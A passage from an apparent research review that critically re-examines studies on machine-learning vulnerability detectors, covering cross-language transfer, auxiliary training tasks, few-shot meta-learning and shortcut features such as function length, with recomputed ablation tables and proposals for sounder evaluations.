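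Zhang and colleagues argue that most of the vulnerability types on a 2023 list of the most dangerous ones don't depend on the language, naming only null pointer dereference and code injection as exceptions. This is too optimistic, since the list also includes out-of-bounds writes and use-after-free errors. C and C++ supply more than half of the vulnerable functions in their data, and what a detector learns about memory errors from those functions is of little use in Python.

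Yusuf and Jiang looked at transfer for individual flaw types. They counted how many vulnerable C functions each model caught, and how many examples of each type its training data contained:

| Vulnerability type | Caught in C after training on C | After training on PHP | After training on Python | Training examples in C / PHP / Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | 36 | 36 | 19 | 353 / 1 / 68 |
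| Buffer overflow (CWE-119) | 23 | 23 | 7 | 274 / 0 / 26 |
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 20 | 20 | 6 | 230 / 136 / 153 |

They take this as evidence that models can recognise similar flaws across languages. But the PHP model, which had trained on one out-of-bounds read and no buffer overflows, caught exactly as many of these flaws as the C model did. The two models would also match if both flagged nearly all C code, and the results can't rule this out because the table includes only hits.

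The 68 out-of-bounds reads in Python are also odd. Vulnerability databases of this kind label code by the commit that fixed a flaw, so these may come from Python files that programmers changed while repairing C code in the same project. If so, a model trained on them learns to classify harmless Python code as vulnerable.

Even when languages share a flaw, a model must detect both the risky operation and any protection against it, and the form of that protection varies between languages and libraries. Safe code also reads user input and queries a database, for example, but it may protect the query by passing the input as a separate parameter. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B flagged as vulnerable 99.1% of the safe Java samples for SQL injection and all of those for command injection. It detected risky operations but almost never detected the protection that made the code safe.

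## Extra training tasks in vulnerability detection

Some teams train a vulnerability detector on extra tasks, such as finding the lines that cause a flaw, classifying its type or explaining how it works. They hope a model that has to locate and explain flaws can't rely on shortcuts as easily as one that only predicts whether code is vulnerable.

This is plausible because a yes-or-no label on a balanced dataset carries one bit of information, while picking the faulty line out of 32 carries roughly five. A cue such as function length also gives almost no help in finding the faulty line.

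The model can still base its verdict on such cues. In the designs below, it gives its verdict separately from the explanation or before it, so the explanation can't influence the verdict once the detector is in use. The extra tasks affect the verdict only by changing the model's weights during training. Training a model to reason before it answers is a different method. Extra tasks can also have shortcuts; for example, a model might often find the faulty line just by picking the one with a memory copy.

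If the hypothesis is right, a model trained with extra tasks should beat the same model trained on labels alone, and by more on unfamiliar code. The advantage should also shrink if the lines and explanations in the training data are wrong.

### How VulLLM builds its extra tasks

The best-known test of the idea is VulLLM, from Du, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization-Enhanced Code Vulnerability Detection via Multi-Task Instruction Fine-Tuning*. It trains a language model to detect, locate and explain flaws in C and C++ code. The team prepared the training data as follows:

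1. Take security patches from a collection called PatchDB and treat the lines that each patch deletes as the faulty lines.
2. Use a program dependency graph to find the statements directly connected to those lines, either because data flows between them or because one controls whether the other runs. Look up the flaw's public description as well.
3. Ask GPT-4 whether the code is buggy. Then give it the right verdict, the public description, the faulty lines and the connected statements in turn, and ask it to check its previous answer each time.
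4. Have GPT-4 write a final explanation, and manually remove the cases where its judgement is still wrong.
5. Turn the results into instructions. The same function can appear with a request for a verdict (0 or 1), for the faulty lines or for an explanation.

The checks in step 3 can change the explanation a lot. For example, GPT-4 first attributed the flaw in the function `svg_probe` to a buffer overrun. Given the extra information, it described an infinite loop, which matches the public record.

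Step 1 is less reliable because many flaws are missing checks. A patch that only adds a check deletes no lines, so this method has no faulty line to extract.

Du and colleagues fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B on all three tasks together. The detection data came from DiverseVul and Devign and contained 23,078 training functions. The main version had only 694 auxiliary examples, about 3% of the total. They also replaced 10% of the identifiers with random names from the dataset to make the model less dependent on project-specific names.

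### Scores on four unseen datasets

VulLLM averaged an F1 of 64.16 on four datasets kept out of training (BigVul, CVEfixes, ReVeal and Juliet). UniXcoder, the best of seven baselines, averaged 59.09. It has 126 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as VulLLM, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra tasks.

Datasets left out of training may still include projects the model was trained on, because the training data covers 797 projects and Du and colleagues don't mention removing them from the test sets. ReVeal is probably the most distinct of the three datasets of real code, since it comes from Chromium and Debian packages, while the other two draw on GitHub and the US National Vulnerability Database.

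The scores are also low in absolute terms. According to the paper's appendix, the team balanced all the test sets so that half the functions are vulnerable. Flagging every function as vulnerable would therefore score 66.7, which is higher than VulLLM's score on any of the four unseen datasets.

Du and colleagues report only F1, so VulLLM may still be better than that comparison suggests. A detector that flagged 90% of functions at random would match VulLLM's F1 of 64, but so would one with 70% precision and 59% recall, which would be far more useful than one that flags everything. UniXcoder's 59 would correspond to flagging 72% at random, so the gap between the two models could come partly or wholly from how often each one flags a function.

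### The ablation, recomputed

A fairer control is the same CodeLlama model trained on labels alone. Du and colleagues include this control in their ablation and summarise the results as an average over all six datasets. The table separates the four unseen datasets from the two used in training.

| Model | BigVul | CVEfixes | ReVeal | Juliet | Average, unseen datasets | Average, training datasets |
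|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 56.1 | 59.4 | 59.6 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 66.7 |
| CodeLlama, labels only | 56.2 | 59.5 | 60.3 | 70.9 | 61.7 | 67.1 |
| With identifier replacement | 53.4 | 59.6 | 52.9 | 63.0 | 57.2 | 66.6 |
| With auxiliary tasks | 59.8 | 61.5 | 65.7 | 66.5 | 63.3 | 67.0 |
| With both (VulLLM) | 64.4 | 61.9 | 64.5 | 65.8 | 64.2 | 71.3 |

On the unseen datasets, the auxiliary tasks add about 6.9 points with identifier replacement (57.2 to 64.2), but only about 1.6 points without it (61.7 to 63.3).

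In their main ablation, Du and colleagues report that removing multi-task learning cuts average F1 by 9.3%. The ablation removes one part of the full system at a time, so the version without auxiliary tasks still has identifier replacement, which on its own lowered the average on unseen datasets by 4.5 points. Much of what the auxiliary tasks seem to add in the full system therefore makes up for that loss. Du and colleagues don't discuss the smaller gain from adding these tasks to a model trained on unaltered code.

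It is unclear why the two parts interact so strongly. Random names may remove useful information along with misleading cues, and the auxiliary tasks may help make up for what is lost. The interaction could also be partly noise, because 6.9 points is a large change for 694 extra examples, and the paper gives one score for each version and no variation between runs.

The smaller estimate also combines opposite results. Without identifier replacement, the auxiliary tasks raised F1 on all three datasets of real code, by 3.6 points on average, but lowered it by 4.4 points on Juliet, a collection of artificial test programs. On real code, the label-only CodeLlama barely outperformed UniXcoder, so VulLLM's lead there isn't simply due to its larger model.

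The gains were also larger on unseen datasets than on the training datasets, as the hypothesis predicts. With identifier replacement, the auxiliary tasks added 6.9 points on unseen datasets and 4.7 on the training datasets. Without it, they added 1.6 points on unseen datasets and nothing on the training datasets.

These results could still reflect a change in how often the model flags code as vulnerable. Random flagging would give an F1 of 57.2 at a flag rate of 67%, and 64.2 at a rate of 90%. Precision and recall for each version would help show whether the flag rate changed.

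### More auxiliary data and renamed code

Du and colleagues also tried adding auxiliary examples. Many functions had been too long for the original limit of 512 tokens, so they raised the limit in two steps:

| Token limit | Auxiliary examples | DiverseVul (in training) | ReVeal (unseen) | Average, six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 694 | 71.0 | 64.5 | 66.5 |
| 1,024 | 1,509 | 69.7 | 64.4 | 66.8 |
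| 2,048 | 2,138 | 68.7 | 67.0 | 66.9 |

F1 rose on the unseen ReVeal dataset and fell on DiverseVul. Du and colleagues suggest that the model relied more on features that all the tasks share and less on fine details of the original training set. That would fit the hypothesis, but the longer input limit also gives the model more of each function as input, so the extra examples may not be the cause. The middle setting doubled the auxiliary data but did not improve results on ReVeal.

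VulLLM was also more robust than UniXcoder when the team altered the test code to mislead the models. Its F1 averaged 34.1 across three kinds of attack on two datasets, compared with 20.3 for UniXcoder. Two of the attacks rename identifiers, which was also done in VulLLM's training, and the team didn't attack the versions without auxiliary tasks. VulLLM's advantage could therefore come from identifier replacement during training or from its larger size. Its relative advantage was smallest for the third attack, which inserts code that has no effect (44.6 against 34.9).

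### Explanations as a dialogue

Yang and colleagues provide a clearer test of explanations. They trained CodeLlama-13B on dialogues in which a teacher explains each flaw to a student. When their detector, MSIVD, is in use, a separate classification layer classifies code as vulnerable or not.

The team split one dataset, PreciseBugs, at January 2023, when the base model's own training data ended. They trained on data from before that date and tested on data from after it. This makes it less likely that the model had memorised the answers, but the same projects can appear in both the training and test data. The dataset covers only C and C++ because the team's first training runs on several languages were too noisy.

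About 20% of the samples were vulnerable, so flagging every sample would give an F1 of 0.33. The last column is calculated from that share and the published precision and recall.

| Version of CodeLlama-13B | Precision | Recall | F1 | Approximate false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 46% |
| Labels only | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 8% |
| Single-round dialogue | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 7% |
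| Multi-round dialogue | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 21% |

The full dialogue more than doubled recall with little loss of precision, and its F1 is well above what flagging every sample as vulnerable would give. This is better evidence that extra tasks help than VulLLM's scores are. The safe samples were repaired code, which should be harder to tell apart from flawed code than unrelated functions.

Some of the gain still comes from flagging more code as vulnerable. Lowering the label-only model's threshold would also have increased its recall, with some loss of precision, and the paper doesn't show how much this would have narrowed the gap. Comparing the models by PR-AUC would have avoided relying on a single threshold.

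The amount of training may also have differed. MSIVD had ten epochs of dialogue training, whereas the team trained LineVul, its main label-only baseline, for five epochs. On PreciseBugs, LineVul's scores are identical to those of the label-only version in the table.

The single-round result makes the cause harder to identify. The paper says in one place that this version included the explanations, but suggests in another that only the multi-round dialogue had them. If the single-round version included them, explanations added just 0.02 to F1, and splitting them into several rounds added the other 0.15. That would be surprising if explanations themselves prevent shortcuts.

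Yang and colleagues also report that F1 on BigVul rose from 0.71 with labels alone to 0.90 with the multi-round dialogue, but these results deserve less weight. The data was not split by project or date, and CodeLlama scored 0.74 before any fine-tuning, which they attribute to memorisation. The single-round version's published F1 of 0.81 also doesn't match its precision of 0.86 and recall of 0.61, which give an F1 of 0.71, the same as labels alone.

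BigVul scores also depend heavily on the set-up. In *Llama-based source code vulnerability detection* (2025), a smaller Llama model reached an F1 of about 0.95 on BigVul with labels alone. Fine-tuned CodeBERT scored 0.92 in the same paper but 0.21 in MSIVD's comparison. The class ratios seem to differ, so the papers' scores aren't directly comparable. On PrimeVul, a harder dataset, the best Llama version only matched UniXcoder's F1 of 0.77.

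Yang and colleagues also suggest that training with explanations reduces overfitting, because the training loss on BigVul took 400 steps to fall to about 0.2 with explanations and only 50 with labels alone. However, a paragraph of explanation is harder to predict than a yes-or-no label, so the loss would fall more slowly even if the model were memorising both.

### Predicting types and locating lines

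Researchers have also tested whether tasks about flaws help each other when none of them is yes-or-no detection. In *Improving vulnerability type prediction and line-level detection via adversarial training-based data augmentation*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained one model to name a flaw's CWE type and find the faulty lines. In their system, EDAT-MTL, both tasks share an encoder, and each task's prediction also guides where the other task's part of the model focuses.

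The team divided BigVul into training, validation and test sets with the same mix of CWE types in each. They didn't hold out any project or CWE type, so the results measure performance on familiar kinds of code.

The control used the same encoder and training settings but learned only to predict types. The table shows F1 for type prediction:

| Encoder | Types only | Types and lines | With adversarial training too |
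|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 48.6 | 59.7 | 72.8 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 51.9 | 62.6 | 73.9 |
| CodeT5 | 54.6 | 64.3 | 74.8 |

Adding line detection raised F1 by about 10 to 11 points with each encoder, but the joint model was trained on line labels, which the control was not. The joint model may also have had extra parts, such as the links between the tasks, since the paper doesn't say whether the control kept any of them.

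The paper also reports a large improvement in finding faulty lines. With CodeT5, checking the 20% of lines that the model ranked highest found 63% of the faulty lines, compared with 36% for the control. But the control was never trained to find faulty lines, so this comparison doesn't show that learning types helps a model find them. Showing that would require a comparison with a model trained only to find faulty lines.

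Adversarial training, the last column, makes small changes to identifier embeddings, chosen to increase the loss. It serves much the same purpose as VulLLM's random names and added another 10 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues didn't test it without the second task, so we can't tell from their results whether the two techniques interact as they did in VulLLM.

The loss weights also behave differently from the paper's description. The total loss is

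L = λL(type) + (1 − λ)L(lines), with λ = 1 / (1 + e^(−V − H))

where V is the variance of the line predictions and H is the entropy of the type predictions, a measure of how uncertain they are. Chen and colleagues say that this shifts attention to the lines when the model is unsure about the type. In the formula as printed, more uncertainty raises λ and puts more weight on the type. If V is 0 and H is 2, for example, the type loss gets 88% of the weight. Since neither V nor H can be negative, the line loss never gets more than half.

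Rozanov, who attached a bug-finding head to a language model, trained models on one set of Python bugs and tested how well they found buggy lines in 67 files from a new set of 12 projects. For the largest model, the top-ranked line was buggy in 10.3% of files on familiar data and 13.8% on the new set, a difference of only about two files in a set this small. The share of files with a buggy line among the top five fell from 36.6% to 29.2%.

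This is evidence that line-finding can transfer, but not that extra tasks improve it, because only the bug loss trained the new parts. Rozanov also doesn't report the ordinarily fine-tuned baseline's results on the new projects.

### Comments that don't mention the flaw

The extra task doesn't have to concern vulnerabilities. In *Learning Generalizable Multimodal Representations for Software Vulnerability Detection*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to match each function with a one-sentence comment on what it does. A larger model wrote the comments, with instructions not to mention security.

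MultiVul trains with a loss that is low when a function's embedding is closer to the embedding of its own comment than to those of the other comments in the batch. It repeats this matching on copies of the code and comments slightly altered by randomly swapping or deleting pieces. Another loss term keeps each copy's embedding close to the original's. After training, the detector takes only code as input.

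The control is good because it uses the same base model and the same labelled functions, without comments. The team tried four base models and tested each on a dataset it hadn't been trained on. The table shows results for models trained on Devign and tested on DiverseVul, where flagging every function as vulnerable would give an F1 of 66.7 and an accuracy of 50%.

| Base model | F1, code only | F1, MultiVul | Accuracy, code only | Accuracy, MultiVul |
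|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 33.0 | 50.7 | 54.2% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 62.0 | 66.3 | 48.1% | 50.6% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 65.7 | 67.9 | 55.1% | 58.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 58.0 | 63.8 | 54.2% | 59.9% |

Accuracy rose with every base model, by 3.2 points on average, so the gain is probably real but small. It looks larger than it is when measured by F1. DeepSeek-Coder's F1 rose by 17.7 points, mainly because the model found 44% of the flaws instead of 23%, but its precision fell slightly and its accuracy rose by only 1.4 points.

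The gain is also small compared with the accuracy lost when the training and test data come from different datasets. MultiVul with Qwen2.5-Coder scored 93.6% accuracy on DiverseVul when trained on that dataset, but 50.6% when trained on Devign.

In the other direction, from DiverseVul to Devign, MultiVul's F1 was between 62.8 and 63.7, while flagging every function as vulnerable would score 62.7. Recall was about 98% with two of the base models, and the DeepSeek-Coder version flagged roughly 96% of the safe functions.

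Dong and colleagues note that some models had a higher F1 on Devign after training on DiverseVul than after training on Devign itself, and suggest that the models learned more from DiverseVul's wider range of projects. For DeepSeek-Coder, training on DiverseVul instead of Devign raised F1 from 41.4 to 62.8 but lowered accuracy from 61.0% to 47.3%. The model flagged almost everything as vulnerable, which is a simpler explanation for its higher F1.

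The ablation casts doubt on how much the comments help. Matching the original code with its comments, without the altered copies, changed accuracy on the unseen dataset by an average of only 0.2 points for models trained on Devign and 0.3 for those trained on DiverseVul. Most of the benefit appeared only when the altered copies and the extra loss term were both used. That combination might work without any comments, but Dong and colleagues didn't test this.

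### Does the content of the extra tasks matter?

An extra task can improve a detector even if the model learns nothing useful from its labels, because it makes the training data harder to memorise. *X-LocVul* (2026) controls for this by comparing training on the correct CWE types with training on shuffled types, which keep the extra loss but no longer describe the flaw. If both help equally, the benefit doesn't come from the information in the labels. VulLLM could be tested the same way, by pairing each function with the faulty lines and explanation of another.

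It is also unclear whether the models learned the extra tasks. Du and colleagues report only detection scores, and Yang and colleagues leave the quality of MSIVD's explanations to future work. If a model detects more flaws but explains them wrongly, its explanations probably aren't why it improved.

Some evidence links skill at detecting vulnerabilities with skill at explaining them, even in models that weren't trained on the two tasks together. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) had people grade the explanations of several prompted models. Claude Haiku 4.5 got the lowest possible mark for correctness in 1.2% of cases, while GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, which were worse at detection, got it in 6.1% and 6.8%. A generally stronger model would do better at both tasks, so this doesn't show that learning to explain improves detection.

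Nobody seems to have published an independent attempt to replicate VulLLM or MSIVD. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) reran several related detectors that look up similar code or security knowledge before giving a verdict. One system's accuracy and recall came within 1% of the published figures, but another's recall on Python was off by 58%. The researchers call a result weakly reproducible if it differs from the original by 1% to 5%. VulLLM's gain from auxiliary tasks without identifier replacement is about 2.6% of the label-only score, so a rerun that differed by that much could erase it.

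## Recognising new vulnerability types from few examples

In theory, a new vulnerability type is the shift that suits meta-learning best, because there are many types and most have few labelled examples. Basheer, Islam and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Based Hybrid Framework for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, report that the DiverseVul dataset contains 18,945 vulnerable functions across 150 CWE types. That averages about 126 per type, but the common types have far more, so an ordinary detector trains on few examples of the rare ones. Meta-learning can treat each type as a small task, and 150 types provide far more variety than the two source languages that CDCS used for code search.

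### One episode

Suppose a team wants a detector that can learn to recognise use-after-free errors (CWE-416) from K = 5 vulnerable functions. The team removes CWE-416 from the training data and then repeats four steps:

1. Choose one of the remaining types, such as SQL injection (CWE-89).
2. Draw five functions with that flaw and five safe functions as the support set.
3. Draw 15 more of each as the query set.
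4. Adapt a copy of the model on the support set, measure its loss on the query set and update the starting weights, as in MAML.

Researchers call one such round an episode. At test time, the team adapts the model on five use-after-free functions and five safe ones, then tests it on other functions. The team should repeat this with many different draws, because five examples can easily be unrepresentative.

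If the negative examples are always safe functions, one general flaw detector could solve every episode without using the support set. Adding functions with other flaws to the negatives prevents this. A function with a buffer overflow is then a positive example in one episode and a negative one in another, so the model must use the support set to identify which flaw to look for. However, the model also learns to ignore every other flaw, which may not be what the team wants.

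### Six systems in about six years

Few researchers have tried to recognise new vulnerability types from a handful of examples. For *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026), Khalal, Fettal and colleagues searched four databases up to October 2025 for vulnerability detectors that reduce the need for labels. Their main set has 46 studies, and they name only four detectors under few-shot and meta-learning: Few-VulD, a detector by Ju and colleagues, Vul-Mirror, and a Proto-MAML system for code review. They don't discuss the CodeBERT detector of Basheer and colleagues or a 2020 experiment on cross-site scripting, which bring the total to six.

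Few-VulD trains a small token encoder with a MAML-family method. Its input is program slices, which keep only statements linked by data or control dependencies. A few gradient steps are meant to adapt the detector to a new flaw pattern. Ju and colleagues also use MAML episodes, but they simplify the code first to reduce noise and combine a token encoder with a graph network that processes the syntax tree. Khalal and colleagues give no scores for either system and avoid pooling results across studies with different set-ups. They list Few-VulD among the detectors that can be brittle when the support set changes.

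The original papers omit much of the information needed to compare them. Only eight of the 46 studies state how many labelled examples they used per class. Khalal and colleagues often found no exact data splits, no description of how duplicates were removed, and no code. These gaps matter more with five examples than with 5,000, because one near copy of a test function in the support set can decide the result. Six studies report neither their hardware nor any other measure of the computing resources they used.

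Khalal and colleagues still recommend few-shot and meta-learning to teams that must adapt to several CWE types with few examples of each, because, they say, the methods are designed for this. They also cite Few-VulD, Vul-Mirror and the Proto-MAML system as having shown that some types can be learned from very small support sets, but that conclusion is too strong for Vul-Mirror and the Proto-MAML system.

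### Matching copies of known flaws

*Vul-Mirror* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents a detector for vulnerable code that programmers have copied from elsewhere. In what is called a 5-way 1-shot task, a network scores a function's similarity, from 0 to 1, to one example of each of five known vulnerabilities. The model resembles a prototypical network, except that it also learns the similarity measure.

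Each class in Vul-Mirror is a single disclosed flaw, not a CWE type. The team collected 5,258 flaws from five operating systems and used simple rules to make three synthetic clones of each, by copying the function, renaming its variables, or inserting and deleting statements. Preprocessing strips comments and replaces variable names with placeholders, so copied and renamed clones are almost identical to the original when they reach the network. He and colleagues indicate that most of the samples had inserted or deleted statements, which is a harder case.

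Vul-Mirror reported an F1 of 94.1% on a random 20% of the data, although its published precision and recall imply 96.0%. Every sample in that test was vulnerable, so the model only had to find the most similar known flaw. The paper doesn't say whether the split kept all four versions of a flaw together. VulDeePecker, an ordinary neural detector trained on the same flaws and their patches, scored 75.4%. It is normally used to separate vulnerable code from safe code, so this isn't a clean comparison of training methods.

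The team then tested Vul-Mirror on 13 vulnerable clones and 417 safe functions. The counts below follow from the published rates.

| Similarity threshold | Flaws found (of 13) | False alarms (of 417) | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 26.7% |
| 0.65 | 11 | 8 | 57.9% | 68.8% |
| 0.50 | 13 | 26 | 33.3% | 50.0% |

The best F1 is about 25 points lower than in the first test, and even that figure comes from the best of three thresholds tried on the same functions. The safe functions also included no patched versions, which are the hardest to tell from vulnerable code. Vul-Mirror also compares suspicious functions with the patch, which might remove some false alarms, but the table doesn't include this step.

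He and colleagues say that their method finds only cloned vulnerabilities. It may be useful for that, but it doesn't show that a model can learn what a use-after-free error is from one example and then find a different one in unrelated code.

### Finding the answer in a passage

Two other systems treat the problem as reading comprehension. The model gets a question and a passage, and it marks where the answer starts and ends.

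In *Question–Answer Methodology for Vulnerable Source Code Review*, Corona-Fraga, Hernandez-Suarez and colleagues (2025) applied Proto-MAML to BERT, a language model pre-trained on ordinary text. They report an average F1 of 98.78% on PHP, Java, C and C++, and the same exact-match score.

In their worked example, the question contains the code and asks why it is vulnerable, so it already assumes that the code is vulnerable. The passage gives the type of flaw, a null pointer dereference (CWE-476), and defines it, then explains the code and provides a corrected version. The right answer starts at the words "In this code". If other examples follow this pattern, a model could score well by finding where the definition ends and the explanation starts, without analysing the code.

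The reported scores are also arithmetically inconsistent. Average precision is 98.49% and average recall is 98.54%. F1 can't exceed the mean of precision and recall, even when averaged over languages, so the average F1 can be at most about 98.5%, which is lower than the reported figure. Either the team calculated the figures in different ways or one of them is wrong. Testing on the query set also measures performance on unseen examples, which need not belong to an unseen vulnerability type.

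Shin (2020), in *Cross-domain meta-learning for bug finding in the source codes*, used the same format with training tasks from a much more distant domain. The messaging company LINE describes the experiment in its talk *Meta learning for fun and profit* (2020). The target was DOM-based cross-site scripting, where a script on a web page writes attacker-controlled text, such as part of the page's address, into the page. Shin first pre-trained a small encoder on web pages, then meta-trained the model on tasks from SQuAD 2.0, a collection of English reading questions, with 24 samples per task. Finally, Shin trained the model on 23 real cross-site scripting bugs and used six more for validation.

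Meta-training contained no bugs, so it did not include the target type. The model reached an F1 of 40.1, and LINE reports that the meta-trained version did better than a baseline. But with only six validation bugs, getting one more right can raise the average by almost 17 points.

The baseline was fine-tuned on the same bugs, but the layers above its encoder started with random weights, so it had no earlier training in marking an answer in a text. No baseline had ordinary training on SQuAD, which might have taught the same skill, so the gain can't be credited to meta-learning. The CDCS code search experiments also lacked this kind of baseline.

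### High accuracy on the training tasks

Basheer and colleagues' set-up is the closest to the episode above. They combined CodeBERT with MAML and a prototypical classifier, and applied it to real functions from DiverseVul. Each adaptation uses five gradient steps, and the listed settings include three samples for the prototypes. Over five epochs, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 92.5% on the support sets and from 88.1% to 95.7% on the query sets.

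The second figure shows how well the training went, although the paper presents it as evidence that the model generalises to unseen data. The table labels all five epochs as training, and MAML updates its starting weights to reduce the loss on the query sets of the training tasks. Basheer and colleagues mention a separate 20% test set but give no accuracy for it.

Accuracy was also about three points higher on the query sets than on the support sets in every epoch. After adaptation, I would expect higher accuracy on the support sets, since the model has just trained on those examples. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the support accuracy may have been measured before adaptation, or the query sets may have been easier.

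Basheer and colleagues don't say how they divided the functions into tasks or whether they kept any CWE type out of training. They split the data so that each part had the same mix of classes, which is normal practice for measuring performance on familiar data. They also don't report results for CodeBERT fine-tuned on the same functions without MAML. Meta-learning isn't needed to score in the nineties on balanced DiverseVul data, since MultiVul did so without it.

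One of the paper's explanations suggests that the model may rely on shortcuts. The model gave one function a 52% probability of being in the positive class. Common words such as `static`, `int` and `struct` raised that probability, while `skb` and `sockaddr_x25`, which are names from Linux networking code, lowered it. A single borderline example is weak evidence, but ideally a detector would not rely on these words.

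### Balanced episodes and rare flaws

Episodes usually contain as many vulnerable functions as safe ones, but only about 5% of the functions in DiverseVul are vulnerable, and the share can be lower in a real project. As with any balanced test set, this makes precision look higher than it would be in practice. Few-shot adaptation adds another problem, because the model also learns from the support set how common the flaw is.

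Suppose an adapted model gives a function a 90% chance of being vulnerable, and that this is accurate when half of all functions are vulnerable. If only 1% are vulnerable, the odds of 9 to 1 have to be divided by 99, which gives 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. A team that knows roughly how common the flaw is can make this correction by raising the threshold. However, a higher threshold doesn't improve the ranking of the functions, and it can cause the model to miss real flaws. At its highest threshold, Vul-Mirror had no false alarms but missed 11 of the 13 flaws.

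A single vulnerability type can be rare within one project. If 1% of functions are vulnerable and 2% of those have use-after-free errors, a project with 50,000 functions contains ten such errors. Finding even five of them by reading functions at random is impractical. The support set will therefore usually have to come from published fixes in other projects, so the model must handle a new project and a new type at once. Episodes that draw support and query functions from the same pool don't test this.

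Choosing safe functions at random causes a different problem, because the model can use length to tell them from vulnerable ones. Bian and colleagues found that vulnerable functions in PrimeVul tend to be longer than safe ones. If that holds for most CWE types, length helps in nearly every episode, and meta-training will produce starting weights that rely on it. Length will then also help on the held-out type, so the model can pass the test without learning anything about the new flaw. Using repaired versions of the vulnerable functions as the safe examples removes most of this advantage, although repairs leave a length cue of their own.

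### Related types

A model can train on a flaw even when the flaw's CWE number is held out, because the catalogue is a hierarchy and the same flaw can be filed under a more general entry. CWE-119, the general entry for operations outside the bounds of a memory buffer, is a parent of both out-of-bounds reads (CWE-125) and out-of-bounds writes (CWE-787). Corona-Fraga and colleagues list both CWE-119 and CWE-125 among the leading types in C and C++. A study could therefore exclude CWE-125 from training and still train on out-of-bounds reads labelled CWE-119.

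Even when the labels are correct, a vulnerability type can be less new than it looks if the detector has trained on closely related types. The same missing length check can cause both an out-of-bounds write and an out-of-bounds read. Injection flaws are just as closely related, so a detector trained on SQL injection and command injection may learn cross-site scripting easily.

Transfer to similar vulnerability types is useful in practice, since many new flaws resemble old ones. But it is weak evidence of how a detector would do on a type with a different cause, such as a race condition, where the result depends on the order in which two parts of a program run. Studies should report results for similar and dissimilar types separately, because an average over both depends mainly on which types the researchers chose.

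Collecting functions from the commits that repaired them creates further overlap. DiverseVul's functions come from 7,514 commits, an average of about 2.5 vulnerable functions per commit. Functions repaired in the same commit often share a mistake, names and coding style. If one goes into the support set and another into the query set, the model can match them without recognising the vulnerability type.

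### What a sound test would hold out

A convincing test would hold out a whole family of vulnerability types. To test on out-of-bounds reads, for example, researchers would remove every function labelled CWE-119 or any of its descendants from training, including functions that also carry another label. They would keep all functions from the same commit in the same split and take the test functions from projects that appear neither in training nor in the support set.

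Testing a model on a whole family of vulnerabilities that was left out of training can greatly reduce the training data, since memory errors alone make up a large part of the C and C++ data. There are also far fewer families than CWE numbers, which leaves fewer categories to divide between training and testing. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a different family left out each time and report each result separately, since success on injection flaws wouldn't make up for failure on memory errors.

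The test set should include repaired versions of the vulnerable functions and a realistic share of other safe code. Each result should cover many random support sets and include the spread between them. Khalal and colleagues also recommend reporting how performance changes with the number of labels, which a single score at K = 5 can't show.

The baseline should be an ordinary model fine-tuned on the same source types and the same K vulnerable and K safe functions. Researchers should also test this model before training it on the new type. If it already detects that type well, the examples add little and the type may not be meaningfully new.

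Methods other than meta-learning can use the same few labels. *VulFewShot* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used contrastive learning, which trains a model to represent functions with the same flaw type similarly, to classify types with few samples. Its gains were largest for the rarest types, so treating rare types specially can help, at least when they are present in training.

A team can also put the examples into a language model's prompt. Khalal and colleagues suggest prompting or light tuning for teams that have only tens of labelled functions and need to start quickly. *The Impact of Few-Shot Examples for LLM-based Code Vulnerability Detection* notes that the results depend critically on which examples go into the prompt, so unrepresentative support sets are a problem for prompting too. A fair comparison would give the prompted model and the meta-learned one the same examples in every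 draw.

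## When both methods should be expected to fail

Meta-learning and multi-task training both set a model's weights according to how well it performs on its training domains. Good tuning therefore can't make up for training data in which the wrong feature predicts the label, the examples vary too little, some labels are false, or the evidence that determines whether a function is vulnerable is missing.

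### A shortcut in every training domain

Suppose function length predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in every training domain but only 50% of the time in the target domain. The model can also detect the true cause of a flaw, and this cue is right 75% of the time in all domains. Assume the two cues err independently and half the functions are vulnerable.

A model trained on the pooled domains would use both cues, but its predictions would follow length whenever the two disagree, because length has 9 to 1 odds of being right and the true cause has only 3 to 1. For example, the model would give a short function that contains evidence of a flaw a 25% probability of being vulnerable. Its accuracy would therefore fall from 90% in training to 50% on the target, while a model that used only the true cause would score 75% on both.

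MAML is also biased toward using length, because length is predictive in both the support set and the query set of every task. Correcting conflicting gradients doesn't help either, since the tasks' gradients don't conflict over length.

Training on more domains helps only if the shortcut fails in some of them, so adding projects in which long functions tend to be vulnerable would not help. If length is useless in a share s of the training data, predictions based on length are correct 0.9 − 0.4s of the time overall, which falls below 75% only when s exceeds 37.5%.

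Labels from the target domain can reveal the problem. In about 83% of samples of ten target functions, predicting from the true cause would get more labels right than predicting from length. The model would still have to overcome a strong bias toward length using those ten examples.

### The same failure in images

Colored MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits, recreates this situation. The digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time. Its colour predicts the label 90% and 80% of the time in two domains but only 10% in a third. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports results for models trained on the first two domains and tested on the third. Ordinary training and MLDG, a method based on MAML, both scored 10.0%.

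Some methods favour cues whose strength stays the same across domains. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) does this with a meta-learning objective, and its predictions on Colored MNIST hardly changed when the colour cue reversed. This is good evidence that meta-learning can avoid a shortcut, but the method needs the shortcut's strength to vary between training domains. In the length example, the strength is 90% in every training domain, so the method cannot identify the shortcut.

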